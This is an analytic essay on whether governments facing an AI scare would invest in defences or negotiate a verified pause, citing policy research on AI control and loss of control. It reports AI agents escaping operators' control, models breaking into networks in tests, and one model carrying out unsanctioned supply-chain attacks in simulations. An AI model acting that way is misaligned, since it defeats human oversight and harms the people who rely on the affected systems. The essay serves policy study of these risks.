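# After an AI scare: why states may invest in defences instead of negotiating a verified pause

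## What a focusing event is and what states can do after one

When several governments see an AI system do something alarming, each has to decide how to respond. A government can protect itself through countermeasures, such as hardening computer networks, watching for new diseases and writing emergency plans. It can also seek a verified pause, which is an agreement with its rivals to halt or limit the development of more capable AI, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met, with each side able to check that the others are complying. Which response a serious incident would produce depends a good deal on whether governments believe a pause could hold.

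The choice is hardest for two rivals. Suppose that AI software escapes its operators' control and shuts down payment systems in the United States and China for three days. Both governments learn of it on the same afternoon and are frightened. Neither knows whether the other will now rein in its AI companies or push them harder. Nothing on that scale has happened, but *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a report on how AI developers use their own systems internally, describes 2026 as the year of the first real incidents of limited loss of control, involving all the leading AI companies. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop them.

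### The technology and the two countries that lead it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the most capable models keep changing, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute. This definition suits a survey of risks but is awkward for a treaty, which needs a threshold that inspectors can measure.

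*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans, carries out tasks with many steps and uncertain outcomes, and affects its surroundings, for instance by creating files or handing work to other agents. Agents matter here because they could cause an incident even if no one misuses them.

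Both models and agents run on compute, the computing power used to train and operate AI systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that more compute in a model's initial training still makes it more capable, and that developers gain further by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) notes that frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, which makes a large project fairly visible to outsiders, but warns that this could change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, states that spent a year negotiating would then have more than three times as much compute to account for.

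Customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* indicate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. China is still the only other country near the frontier of AI development, so a pause that left out either country would leave a capable developer free to continue. The difference in their computing capacity would also complicate any bargain over what each gives up.

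### Focusing events and policy windows

Political scientists call a shock that pushes a problem up the agenda a focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in 1984 and used it loosely for disasters, symbols that catch on and even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland gave a narrower definition in 1997, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) reproduces. In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls or could fall on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

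The clause about future harm covers what people in AI call a warning shot, an event that exposes a larger danger without being a global catastrophe itself. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 does not meet other parts of the classic definition, since it unfolded over months and experts had expected something like it. A steady rise in what AI systems can do would fail for the same reason, however worrying the trend. An incident that one company reports quietly to one government would also fail, because nobody else would be alarmed at the time. Birkland includes the word "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention an event will draw. In his own research, he looked for effects over the two years after an event.

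*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out Kingdon's larger theory of what happens after a focusing event, along with its later revisions. Kingdon pictured three streams running through a political system, largely independent of one another.

In the problem stream, conditions compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of some through statistics or complaints about existing programmes, and a focusing event can draw their attention to one overnight. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, test them against cost and feasibility, and often wait years for anyone to want them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of office, lobbying and the public mood. Occasionally the three streams come together and briefly open what Kingdon called a policy window. Somebody has to use it, usually an advocate (a "policy entrepreneur") who already has a proposal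 and can present it as the answer to the problem everyone is now discussing.

An issue can reach the agenda without becoming policy. Signé describes later work by Herweg and colleagues that splits the policy window in two. In an agenda window, a recognised problem is paired with a proposal. In a decision window, vetoes and party numbers determine whether the proposal passes. A frightened government may therefore adopt few of the many measures it promises.

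### Why the event does not choose the remedy

The AI incident imagined above would act on the problem stream. It would add nothing to the policy stream, which would already contain proposals for network defence and for a pause, in very different states of readiness. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, writes that focusing events can break deadlocks and speed up existing trends, but "do not by themselves create new politics and policies".

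His clearest case is September 11. The hijackers carried simple weapons through airport checkpoints and got into unlocked cockpits. Congress dealt with both screening and cockpit doors, but the attacks also revived many older ideas about aviation security. The Patriot Act, the criminal-justice law that followed, drew many of its provisions from a wish list that the political right had held for years. The commission that investigated the attacks reported in 2004, long after the main laws had passed.

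School shootings in the United States show that a government's powers also shape its response to a focusing event. Birkland and a colleague found that people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else, but Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, both within its powers. After an AI scare, this tendency favours countermeasures regardless of their merits, because a government can fund its own network defences but needs a rival's agreement for a pause. DeLeo and colleagues add that many laws passed after disasters only give existing institutions more money. A state may therefore respond to an AI scare with defensive spending because it has doubts about a pause, or simply out of administrative habit.

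People can also dispute what the event means. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, the nuclear industry argued that its layers of protection had worked, and an AI company whose engineers contained a runaway agent could argue the same. Blame matters even more. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes crisis exercises at the research organisation RAND in which participants played senior American security officials facing a huge cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

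Kingdon built his theory on American health and transport policy, so it applies less surely to two governments at once, especially when one is a one-party state. Still, it suggests an extra difficulty for joint action, which needs a window to be open in both capitals at the same time and compatible proposals to be ready in each. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, think an AI crisis could create such an opening. They cite the nuclear safety conventions that followed Chernobyl, but accept that crises don't guarantee progress, and they advise drafting treaty texts beforehand. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, made a similar point about American policy in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed a jump in capability. It warned that without prepared options, the next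 such jump might leave officials to choose between a crackdown and simple acceptance.

### The possible responses

Countermeasures are whatever a state can do alone to reduce the harm from dangerous AI. The players in the RAND exercises asked for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, analysts who could study an unfamiliar AI system quickly, and a plan to find compromised machines and shut them down. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes legally requiring companies to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering a serious incident involving a frontier system. The agency could then coordinate containment, investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. None of these measures limits how capable the next model may be.

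Some strategists would centre policy on such measures. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Their strategy aims neither to restrict the pace of progress nor to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that equals people at every intellectual task.

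A government may instead conclude from the scare that AI is now powerful enough to be worth having first, and race ahead. Barnett and Scher, who work at a nonprofit that favours a global halt, say an American national project to do this would have to keep its lead, keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, avoid war with the countries it was outpacing, and keep control of its own systems. They rate the risks of war and loss of control as high. Those ratings are their own judgement, but the list of tasks is hard to dispute. They also describe a variant in which states slow one another down by threatening to sabotage rival projects.

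Communication channels require much less of states because they don't limit anyone's AI development. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend diplomatic back-channels modelled on the Cold War "red phones", along with standing contacts between technical experts. Beijing could use such a channel to ask whether the software in its payment system is an American weapon or the result of an American accident, and get an answer before it retaliates.

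A verified pause is the most demanding option. Barnett and Scher distinguish the capacity to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for monitoring and restricting development. A "Halt" uses that machinery to impose a worldwide moratorium until researchers have good reason to think that work can resume without catastrophe, which Barnett and Scher say might take decades. Pauses could range from a few months' stop on the largest training runs to a generation without new frontier models, and the longer the pause, the more a government would need to see before trusting the arrangement.

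### What combines and what competes

A state can combine most of these responses. Channels are compatible with all the others. Defences fit easily with racing, and Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy. Preparing for a pause overlaps with countermeasures because, as Barnett and Scher note, a state that can monitor large AI projects is also better able to counter terrorists. Only racing and pausing conflict outright, since a government cannot speed up work it has promised to stop.

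Countermeasures and a pause would compete for resources, though probably less for money than for skilled staff. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies will spend $527 billion on capital in 2026, while Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years. A defensive programme and a corps of inspectors would both be small expenses next to the first figure, and a government could afford both, but it would find it harder to staff them. Regulators already struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models, and both efforts would need some of the same specialists, such as those who can trace a rogue agent through a network.

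Attention is even scarcer. Ministers can follow only a few problems at once, and the alarm after a shock is short-lived. Birkland observes that opponents of change know this and try to delay action until the alarm fades and the costs become clear. Delay probably hurts a pause more than it hurts defences. Once a budget has passed, an agency can go on replacing vulnerable software for years without further attention from ministers, but a negotiation between rivals needs heads of government to keep using their political influence to support it.

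### Enforceability and durability

Doubts about a pause can concern its enforceability or its durability, and the two are easily confused. A pause is enforceable if the other parties would detect a violation in time and respond in a way that makes cheating not worth trying. It is durable if the parties would still want to continue it as technology, the balance of power and governments change.

Chip smuggling illustrates weak enforceability. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China through 2025, which would be about a third of China's total compute. The plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so even careful outside analysts working after the fact cannot estimate the total to within a factor of five. The smuggling is better evidence of how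 much hardware can cross a border undetected than of how China would treat a promise of its own, because China never agreed to these restrictions.

The American withdrawals from climate accords and from the World Health Organization, which Wilkinson and colleagues mention, illustrate weak durability. The United States announced that it was leaving, so better inspectors would have made no difference. Bargaining theorists use the term "commitment problem" for cases where both sides can foresee, when they sign, that one of them will later have reason to break the deal.

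The two doubts have different remedies. A government that worries mainly about cheating has reason to fund better inspection and to delay signing until that inspection is in place. One that expects the pause to end openly in a few years, after an election or a technical advance, gains less from inspection and more from preparing for the pause to end. It might sign and still put most of its money into countermeasures.

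## The case for investing in countermeasures, and how far defences reach

A government that doubts a pause has a practical reason to prefer countermeasures, which don't depend on anyone else's promise. RAND strategist Karl Mueller calls defensive measures "predominantly unconditional" in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A treaty or threat works only if the other side believes it will be carried out, while a hardened data centre works once it is built, whether or not the rival is cheating.

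Defences also help regardless of who caused an incident. A bank with offline copies of its records can reopen after a payment failure whether the culprit was a foreign army, a criminal gang or a runaway AI agent. This is useful when officials disagree about blame, as the players did in Smith and colleagues' exercises. States can start this work before any incident. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* argues for doing so by pointing to past crises, in which policymakers could see the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the worst forms those trends could take, and then had to improvise.

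Jackson also argues that countries can compete by handling AI accidents well. He borrows from the sociologist Charles Perrow the idea of a "normal accident", one that becomes inevitable when a system's parts are so complex and so tightly connected that nobody can foresee how failures will interact. Companies are now adding AI agents to such systems, so Jackson expects damaging incidents to be routine. A country that loses the race to advanced AI but handles accidents better could therefore still gain more over many years, once the cost of accidents is subtracted. His argument covers futures in which single incidents cost up to billions of dollars and stay well short of catastrophe, and it applies less well to an incident from which nobody recovers.

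### Riding out the transition

The "AGI Rideout" strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, builds a national policy on this reasoning. It addresses a widespread belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A government that believes this has reason to race carelessly if it might win and to attack its rival's laboratories if it is losing, so the belief can cause a war even if it is false. Rideout is meant to make both courses less tempting by ensuring that the United States could absorb a shock and respond, whoever reaches AGI first.

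Half of the strategy is to make the AI industry more resilient. Mueller's earlier chapter lists the methods: active defences that intercept attacks, concealment and decoys, hardening, and enough duplication (some of it in allied countries) that no single loss is crippling. Hardening differs with the target, since a data centre needs protection from missiles and a researcher from bribery or assassination. The other half is the ability to counter new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review of the strategy, this would involve a new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, with the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office helping to coordinate.

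Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Another RAND researcher, Mazarr, says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the true source of that stability was guaranteed retaliation. Each superpower had enough weapons that would survive a first strike to hit back, so neither could expect to strike first without suffering retaliation. For AI, the equivalent would be an economy, a government and armed forces that no sudden technical advance could disable before they responded.

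On this view, racing relies on too many things going right. According to the review, the United States must get to AGI first, the advantages must come quickly and last, rivals must hold back from attacking in the meantime, and society must cope with the disruption. If those are five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being correct, the chance that all five hold is only about one in three. Frelinger and Mueller don't propose restricting progress either, because they want to avoid disrupting American development and to leave later leaders as many options as possible.

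RAND's strategists call their strategy relatively cheap, but the review doubts this because it would require new agencies, duplicated facilities and engineers taken from other work. Mueller himself had warned that a state pays for defences up front, and that partial protection may achieve little because an attacker can pick whatever remains exposed. The review also sees a tension over intelligence gathering, since the strategists doubt that a state could tell when its rival was close to AGI, yet want a new agency to spot dangerous military uses of AI in time to counter them. A possible answer is that weapons, unlike training runs, have to leave the laboratory at some point, but according to the review the strategy never develops this properly.

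The speed of the transition is the largest uncertainty. In 2025 Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and he assumed that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to absorb it. One objection in the review is that if AI systems instead improve themselves quickly, withstanding the transition may only postpone defeat. A lead of a few months would then be decisive, and resilience would be a poor investment. But a pause would also be harder to agree on, because a state that cheated would have much more to gain.

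### Talking without signing

A state that invests in countermeasures still has to decide what to say to its rival. Two American proposals published shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 favoured talking to China but rejected an agreement on limits for the time being.

*AI Dialogue with China*, by the Washington free-market think tank R Street, supports crisis channels, voluntary norms and discussion of shared worries, on the model of the Cold War hotline. It opposes any binding constraint, arguing that a limit holds back only the side that honours it. It cites the naval limits that Japan abandoned in the 1930s and the Soviet biological weapons programme that continued in secret under a ban. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but counting a model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) reveals little about what the model can do. R Street concludes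 that outsiders could not tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one.

The argument is stronger on secret cheating than on open withdrawal. Japan left the naval treaties openly, and better measurement would not have stopped it from leaving. R Street also considers parameters but not chips. Chips are easier to find and count, although recent smuggling shows that outsiders miss many of them too.

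McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, does want an agreement eventually. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, he says that at the two countries' only official AI safety dialogue, in 2024, American technical experts set out shared risks while Chinese diplomats complained about export controls. He argues that Beijing will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up, and that nobody could verify them anyway. He therefore proposes confining talks to safety while applying "maximum pressure", which means closing the gaps in chip export controls so that the American lead grows from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He thinks that if China were far behind, it would want limits on American AI and would expect a more capable United States to catch it cheating.

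McGuire also considers waiting for a shock, an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis. He credits the missile crisis with producing the first real nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow nine months later. He doesn't deny that an AI crisis could also lead to agreements, but he refuses to stake American security on a disaster "terrible enough to change Beijing's calculus".

Maximum pressure differs from hardening a power grid because it works by weakening the rival. It also conflicts with the logic of Rideout. Mueller thinks that Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel as desperate as Japan's did in 1941. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that some Americans want. McGuire expects a widening gap to lead Beijing to negotiate, but there is no strong reason to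 rule out the more dangerous reaction.

Events have so far stayed closer to R Street's advice. In November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's account of the meeting added little detail (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

### Threatening a rival's project

A state can also act alone by threatening to sabotage a rival's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If any state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, for example by quietly corrupting a training run or, in the extreme, by destroying the data centre. Knowing this, each government would hold back. This would work something like a pause on the most dangerous projects, but each state would enforce it alone, without a treaty. The name deliberately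 echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues have raised several objections to MAIM. Without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory. Progress in AI has no obvious threshold for deciding when to strike, and a government's intelligence about a rival would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) before its rivals acted might be able to block their attack, which gives each state a reason to hurry. Each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". Mazarr also thinks the nuclear comparison is backwards, because mutual assured destruction kept the peace by making a first strike useless, while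 MAIM depends on everyone being ready to make one.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford questions how much a lead in AI would be worth. China could probably steal an American model's learned parameters, and a country with well-protected nuclear weapons could still deter a rival that had better AI. If so, a state that is behind has less reason to risk war.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, replies that superintelligence itself creates the temptation to sabotage, with or without a doctrine, and that an explicit framework with agreed red lines would at least make the danger more manageable. The prediction is persuasive, since a frightened government might well try sabotage whatever strategists recommend. The argument is less persuasive as a case for choosing MAIM over a verified pause, because a government needs much the same knowledge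 of what is happening inside a rival's data centres to decide when to sabotage them as it does to enforce a pause. Anyone who rejects a pause because cheating would be invisible ought to doubt MAIM for the same reason.

Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also keep up in AI, watch Chinese progress closely and put most of its effort into resilience across society. Mazarr expects AI to arrive in many uneven steps and cause a long series of separate emergencies, which attacking a rival's data centres would not help address. He accepts that a single sudden, decisive threshold would alter this assessment.

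### Defence against cyberattack

Defenders of a computer network must find its weaknesses and repair them before an attacker arrives, contain any intruder who gets in, and restore service afterwards. In 2026 AI made it faster to find weaknesses and to exploit them, though it did not help every defender equally.

Attackers' tools improved very fast. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures the tasks a model can complete on its own by how long they would take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

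AISI also builds simulated company networks and lets models attack them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. By 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network, Zero Energy, without human help in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its designers had not planted a way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what the publicly available versions would do. Even so, models went from taking over the weak network to breaking into this one in only eight months.

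Results were more mixed in tests on real products. The security company Irregular has models look for unknown flaws in actual software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Defenders gained too, partly because they sometimes got the new tools first. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their own software, an arrangement called Project Glasswing.

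Software makers repaired flaws at a record rate. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) pointed out that the developers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs much of the world's computing, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in their core software in one month. The agency also observed that attacks had not yet risen to match (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but those attacks exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations that had done basic security work were still largely safe from them.

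A repair protects only those who install it. An attacker loses very little if its agent crashes a server, but a hospital whose defensive agent does the same may have shut down a ward. Defenders therefore have to test and supervise their tools, and the NCSC's David Chismon says they cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install repairs within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). A software company can do that, but a water utility with twenty-year-old control equipment probably can't, and the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

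Defenders also have limited time. Companies can restrict their own models, but anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that lag is roughly one to one and a half doublings. AISI cautions that this may not hold for the latest jumps in capability. If it does hold, a programme like Glasswing gives defenders about half a year before criminals have something comparable. That is enough time to write patches for the most important software, but far too little to replace old equipment.

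### Defence against engineered disease

Biological defences have more to do than software defences, and most take longer to build. They have to stop people from obtaining dangerous genetic material, detect outbreaks early, work out whether an outbreak is natural and where it came from, and then produce and distribute tests, treatments and vaccines. A software repair can reach millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and given to patients, even if an AI system designs it in an afternoon.

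Screening of DNA orders, the main barrier at the start of this chain, already misses some dangerous sequences. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with a database of known pathogens and toxins. In late 2025, researchers used AI design tools to rewrite dangerous proteins while preserving their function, and the genetic sequences encoding them got past most commercial screening programs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites this result, along with trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when a frontier model helped them.

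Someone with a better plan is still a long way from having a weapon. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Mueller, notes that making and delivering an agent on a large scale brings further problems and gives the authorities more chances to notice. He is more worried about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents than about states, which other states can deter and which risk infecting their own people. He also points to a possible exception, a highly infectious agent that AI makes easy to design and that spreads by itself.

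The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense also sees large gains for defenders. AI can spot unusual patterns across human, animal and plant health records, speed up the design of drugs and vaccines, and help investigators trace an agent to the laboratory that made it. But much of what the commission describes still needs funding, including adaptive DNA screening, reference databases for tracing outbreaks and secure facilities for testing models. It also wants the data and experts in place before a crisis. American law does not yet require developers to assess biological risks before they release a model.

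Work on countermeasures is still at an early stage, as a workshop held by RAND and the organisation Helena in January 2026 shows. Its 22 participants produced a varied set of measures with preliminary plans for carrying them out. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes these and the ways each measure might fail.

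A government could improve screening software within months, but a surveillance network or spare vaccine capacity would take years to build. Spending on biological defence after an AI scare would therefore provide little immediate protection. But it would also help against natural epidemics, so a government would not need to resolve its doubts about AI before spending the money.

### Defence against loss of control

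To contain a runaway AI system, defenders need to notice that it is acting outside its instructions, cut off its computing power, revoke its passwords and remove any copies, while keeping essential services running. Much of this is ordinary network security. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, and Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Better basic security by the owners of those systems would have prevented many of these intrusions.

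AI agents are harder to defend against than criminals for two reasons. An agent often starts inside the network, with access its operator gave it, so a defence built to keep outsiders out may not detect it. Agents are also becoming more capable without becoming reliably better behaved. AISI found in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The same model broke into Zero Energy two months later. The simulations don't show how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use, but they suggest that a defence that works against today's agents may fail against the next generation.

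Governments could, within months, write shutdown plans and agree on reporting lines with cloud providers. But reliably controlling very capable systems is a research problem with no completion date, and money alone may not solve it quickly.

Geography also limits what a state can do to protect itself. The United States can strengthen American networks and regulate American laboratories, but it can't make a Chinese company supervise its agents properly, and China can't make an American company do so either. Each country therefore has to deal with the consequences of the other's mistakes. Good defences may be enough if those consequences are a few days of disruption, but if an escaped system could defeat the defences altogether, the only real protection is for nobody to build it, which no state can arrange alone.

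### When defence looks like attack

Critics of a defence-first policy worry about the security dilemma. A state takes steps to make itself safer, its rival cannot be sure of their purpose and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Chinese planners who saw the United States dispersing its data centres, guarding its researchers and setting up a new AI intelligence agency might conclude that it was preparing to pull away from its rivals and wanted protection while it did. The *Analytical Evaluation Report* accuses Rideout's designers of assuming that Beijing would see these measures as they do.

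AI makes intentions unusually hard to read. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so intertwined, and so often identical in function, that a state would have to expose military and economic secrets to prove what its systems were for. Cyber defence is especially difficult because a model that finds flaws for engineers to repair also finds flaws that an intelligence agency can exploit, and a rival cannot tell how the findings were used.

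Mueller replies that most measures for protecting an AI industry provide little offensive power, and that the ability to trace attacks is simply desirable. This is true of much of the list. Backup systems, vaccine factories and disease monitoring threaten nobody. Some defences even protect the rival, since a fix to Linux protects servers in Shanghai as well as in Virginia. The reply is weaker for the second half of Rideout, which is to rapidly develop countermeasures to enemy weapons, because many of those countermeasures would also be weapons. Mueller also concedes that a state cannot "maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure".

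The stronger version of the objection is that if the best tool for defence is always the newest model, every defensive programme becomes a reason to build the next model sooner. Project Glasswing fits this pattern, since defenders benefited from a model that was restricted because of its hacking ability. A government could avoid this by spending its defence money on applying existing models and installing the repairs they produce. Most defenders are furthest behind on installing repairs, so they would lose less protection than it might seem.

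### Whether defences weaken the demand for a pause

Visible defences might also remove the political pressure for anything more. After a scare, people want to see their government act, and a large cybersecurity budget meets that demand. If the spending works, the next incident does less damage and causes less alarm. R Street would count this as a benefit. For anyone who thinks only a pause can deal with the worst cases, it means that governments miss the best time to negotiate one while they are funding defences.

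Defences could also make a state more willing to sign, because it would have less to fear from being cheated. Suppose a government values a pause at 10 units before allowing for cheating, sees a one-in-five chance that its rival will cheat undetected, and would lose 60 if it did. The expected loss from cheating is 12, so the government refuses. Defences that reduce the possible loss to 40 cut the expected loss to 8, and the government should now sign. But if the same defences also make unrestricted AI less frightening, so that the pause is worth only 7, it should refuse again.

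Defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons mainly reduce the harm a state would suffer if that rival cheated on a pause, which makes signing easier. Defences against criminals and minor accidents mainly reduce the value of the pause itself. Neither does much about a severe loss of control, so a government that mainly fears an escaped system would have nearly as much reason to want a pause after the spending as before it.

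## The case for negotiating a verified pause, and what it asks of states

Supporters of a verified pause mostly agree that countermeasures are useful, but they argue that some dangers from advanced AI may have no adequate defence, above all the loss of control over a system far more capable than its operators. If a runaway agent disables a government's payment systems, the government can restore them and improve its defences. It could not do this after losing control of a system that could stop people from ever regaining it.

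The most detailed version of this case is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Barnett and Scher work. It contains a complete draft treaty and explains the reasons for each part. Scher and colleagues think current training methods tend to produce AI agents whose goals conflict with human interests. A model may have trillions of parameters, and nobody can read its goals from them or set those goals by hand. Researchers can test a safety method on weak systems, but they can't rehearse using it on the first system strong enough to take over, and it must work there too.

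They give two reasons why defences would fall short. Some AI-assisted weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ready first, because an AI system could learn to break into power networks before anyone had used AI to secure them. The half-year head start that software defenders now get is a small example of this problem.

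An uncontrollable system would threaten every country, wherever it was built, but neither the United States nor China can gain much by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

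Delay makes a pause harder to arrange. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability, so a government that waits for clear evidence may not get it until the model exists. Inspectors would then have to supervise every computer able to run the model, as well as the few sites able to train a new one. They would also have more chips to find by then, and governments would have more reason to build secret data centres.

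The political argument rests on probabilities. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and they point out that regulators in other fields act on far smaller risks. However, the survey measured worry about AI in general, not how much a pause would help. If the risk is 10% and a pause would halve it, the gain is five percentage points, less any danger the pause itself creates, such as a war over enforcement. Five points would still justify very large sacrifices, so a sceptic would do better to show that a pause would fail than to dispute the 10%.

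### Who would join and who would decide

The draft treaty is open to all countries, but the United States and China would run it as the first members of an Executive Council that sets policy by consensus. A technical body would track chips, check how owners use them and police research. Its director could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

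A council of two can act quickly, but either member can block it. Inspections of suspected secret sites need the council's consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting both countries run their own verification programmes, using their own intelligence agencies and everything the technical body collects.

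### Limits on training

The central rules limit how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can predict that before training. They call their figures best guesses. The table shows the three bands and how long a small and a very large cluster of Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each limit.

| Size of training run | Rule | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
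|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed | Reach the limit in about a week | Reach it in under two minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | Reach the limit in about two years | Reach it in about three hours |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned | More than two years | More than three hours |

The upper limit is deliberately below the frontier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that much compute to train its V3 model, which was near the frontier in mid-2025. Companies could keep using the 50 to 100 larger models that already existed by then, but could add no more than 10²³ operations of training to each.

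For runs in the middle band, a developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data and use only methods from an approved list. Chinese and American inspectors could each refuse permission, so a French company training a medium-sized model would need written consent from an official from each country. Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights (the learned parameters) and training processes. They add that the United States has little reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home.

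Such limits would also deprive people of whatever more capable models could have done for medicine, science and incomes. The draft limits this loss by letting existing models run, permitting research on particular uses such as drug discovery, and exempting medical technology and self-driving vehicles. The loss might be modest in the first few years, when much of the benefit of AI would come from using existing models better. Over decades it would grow, and would include people who died of diseases that better AI might have cured. A supporter can reply that a catastrophe would kill those people too. That reply works if a pause greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe, and it is much easier to defend for a five-year pause than for a forty-year one.

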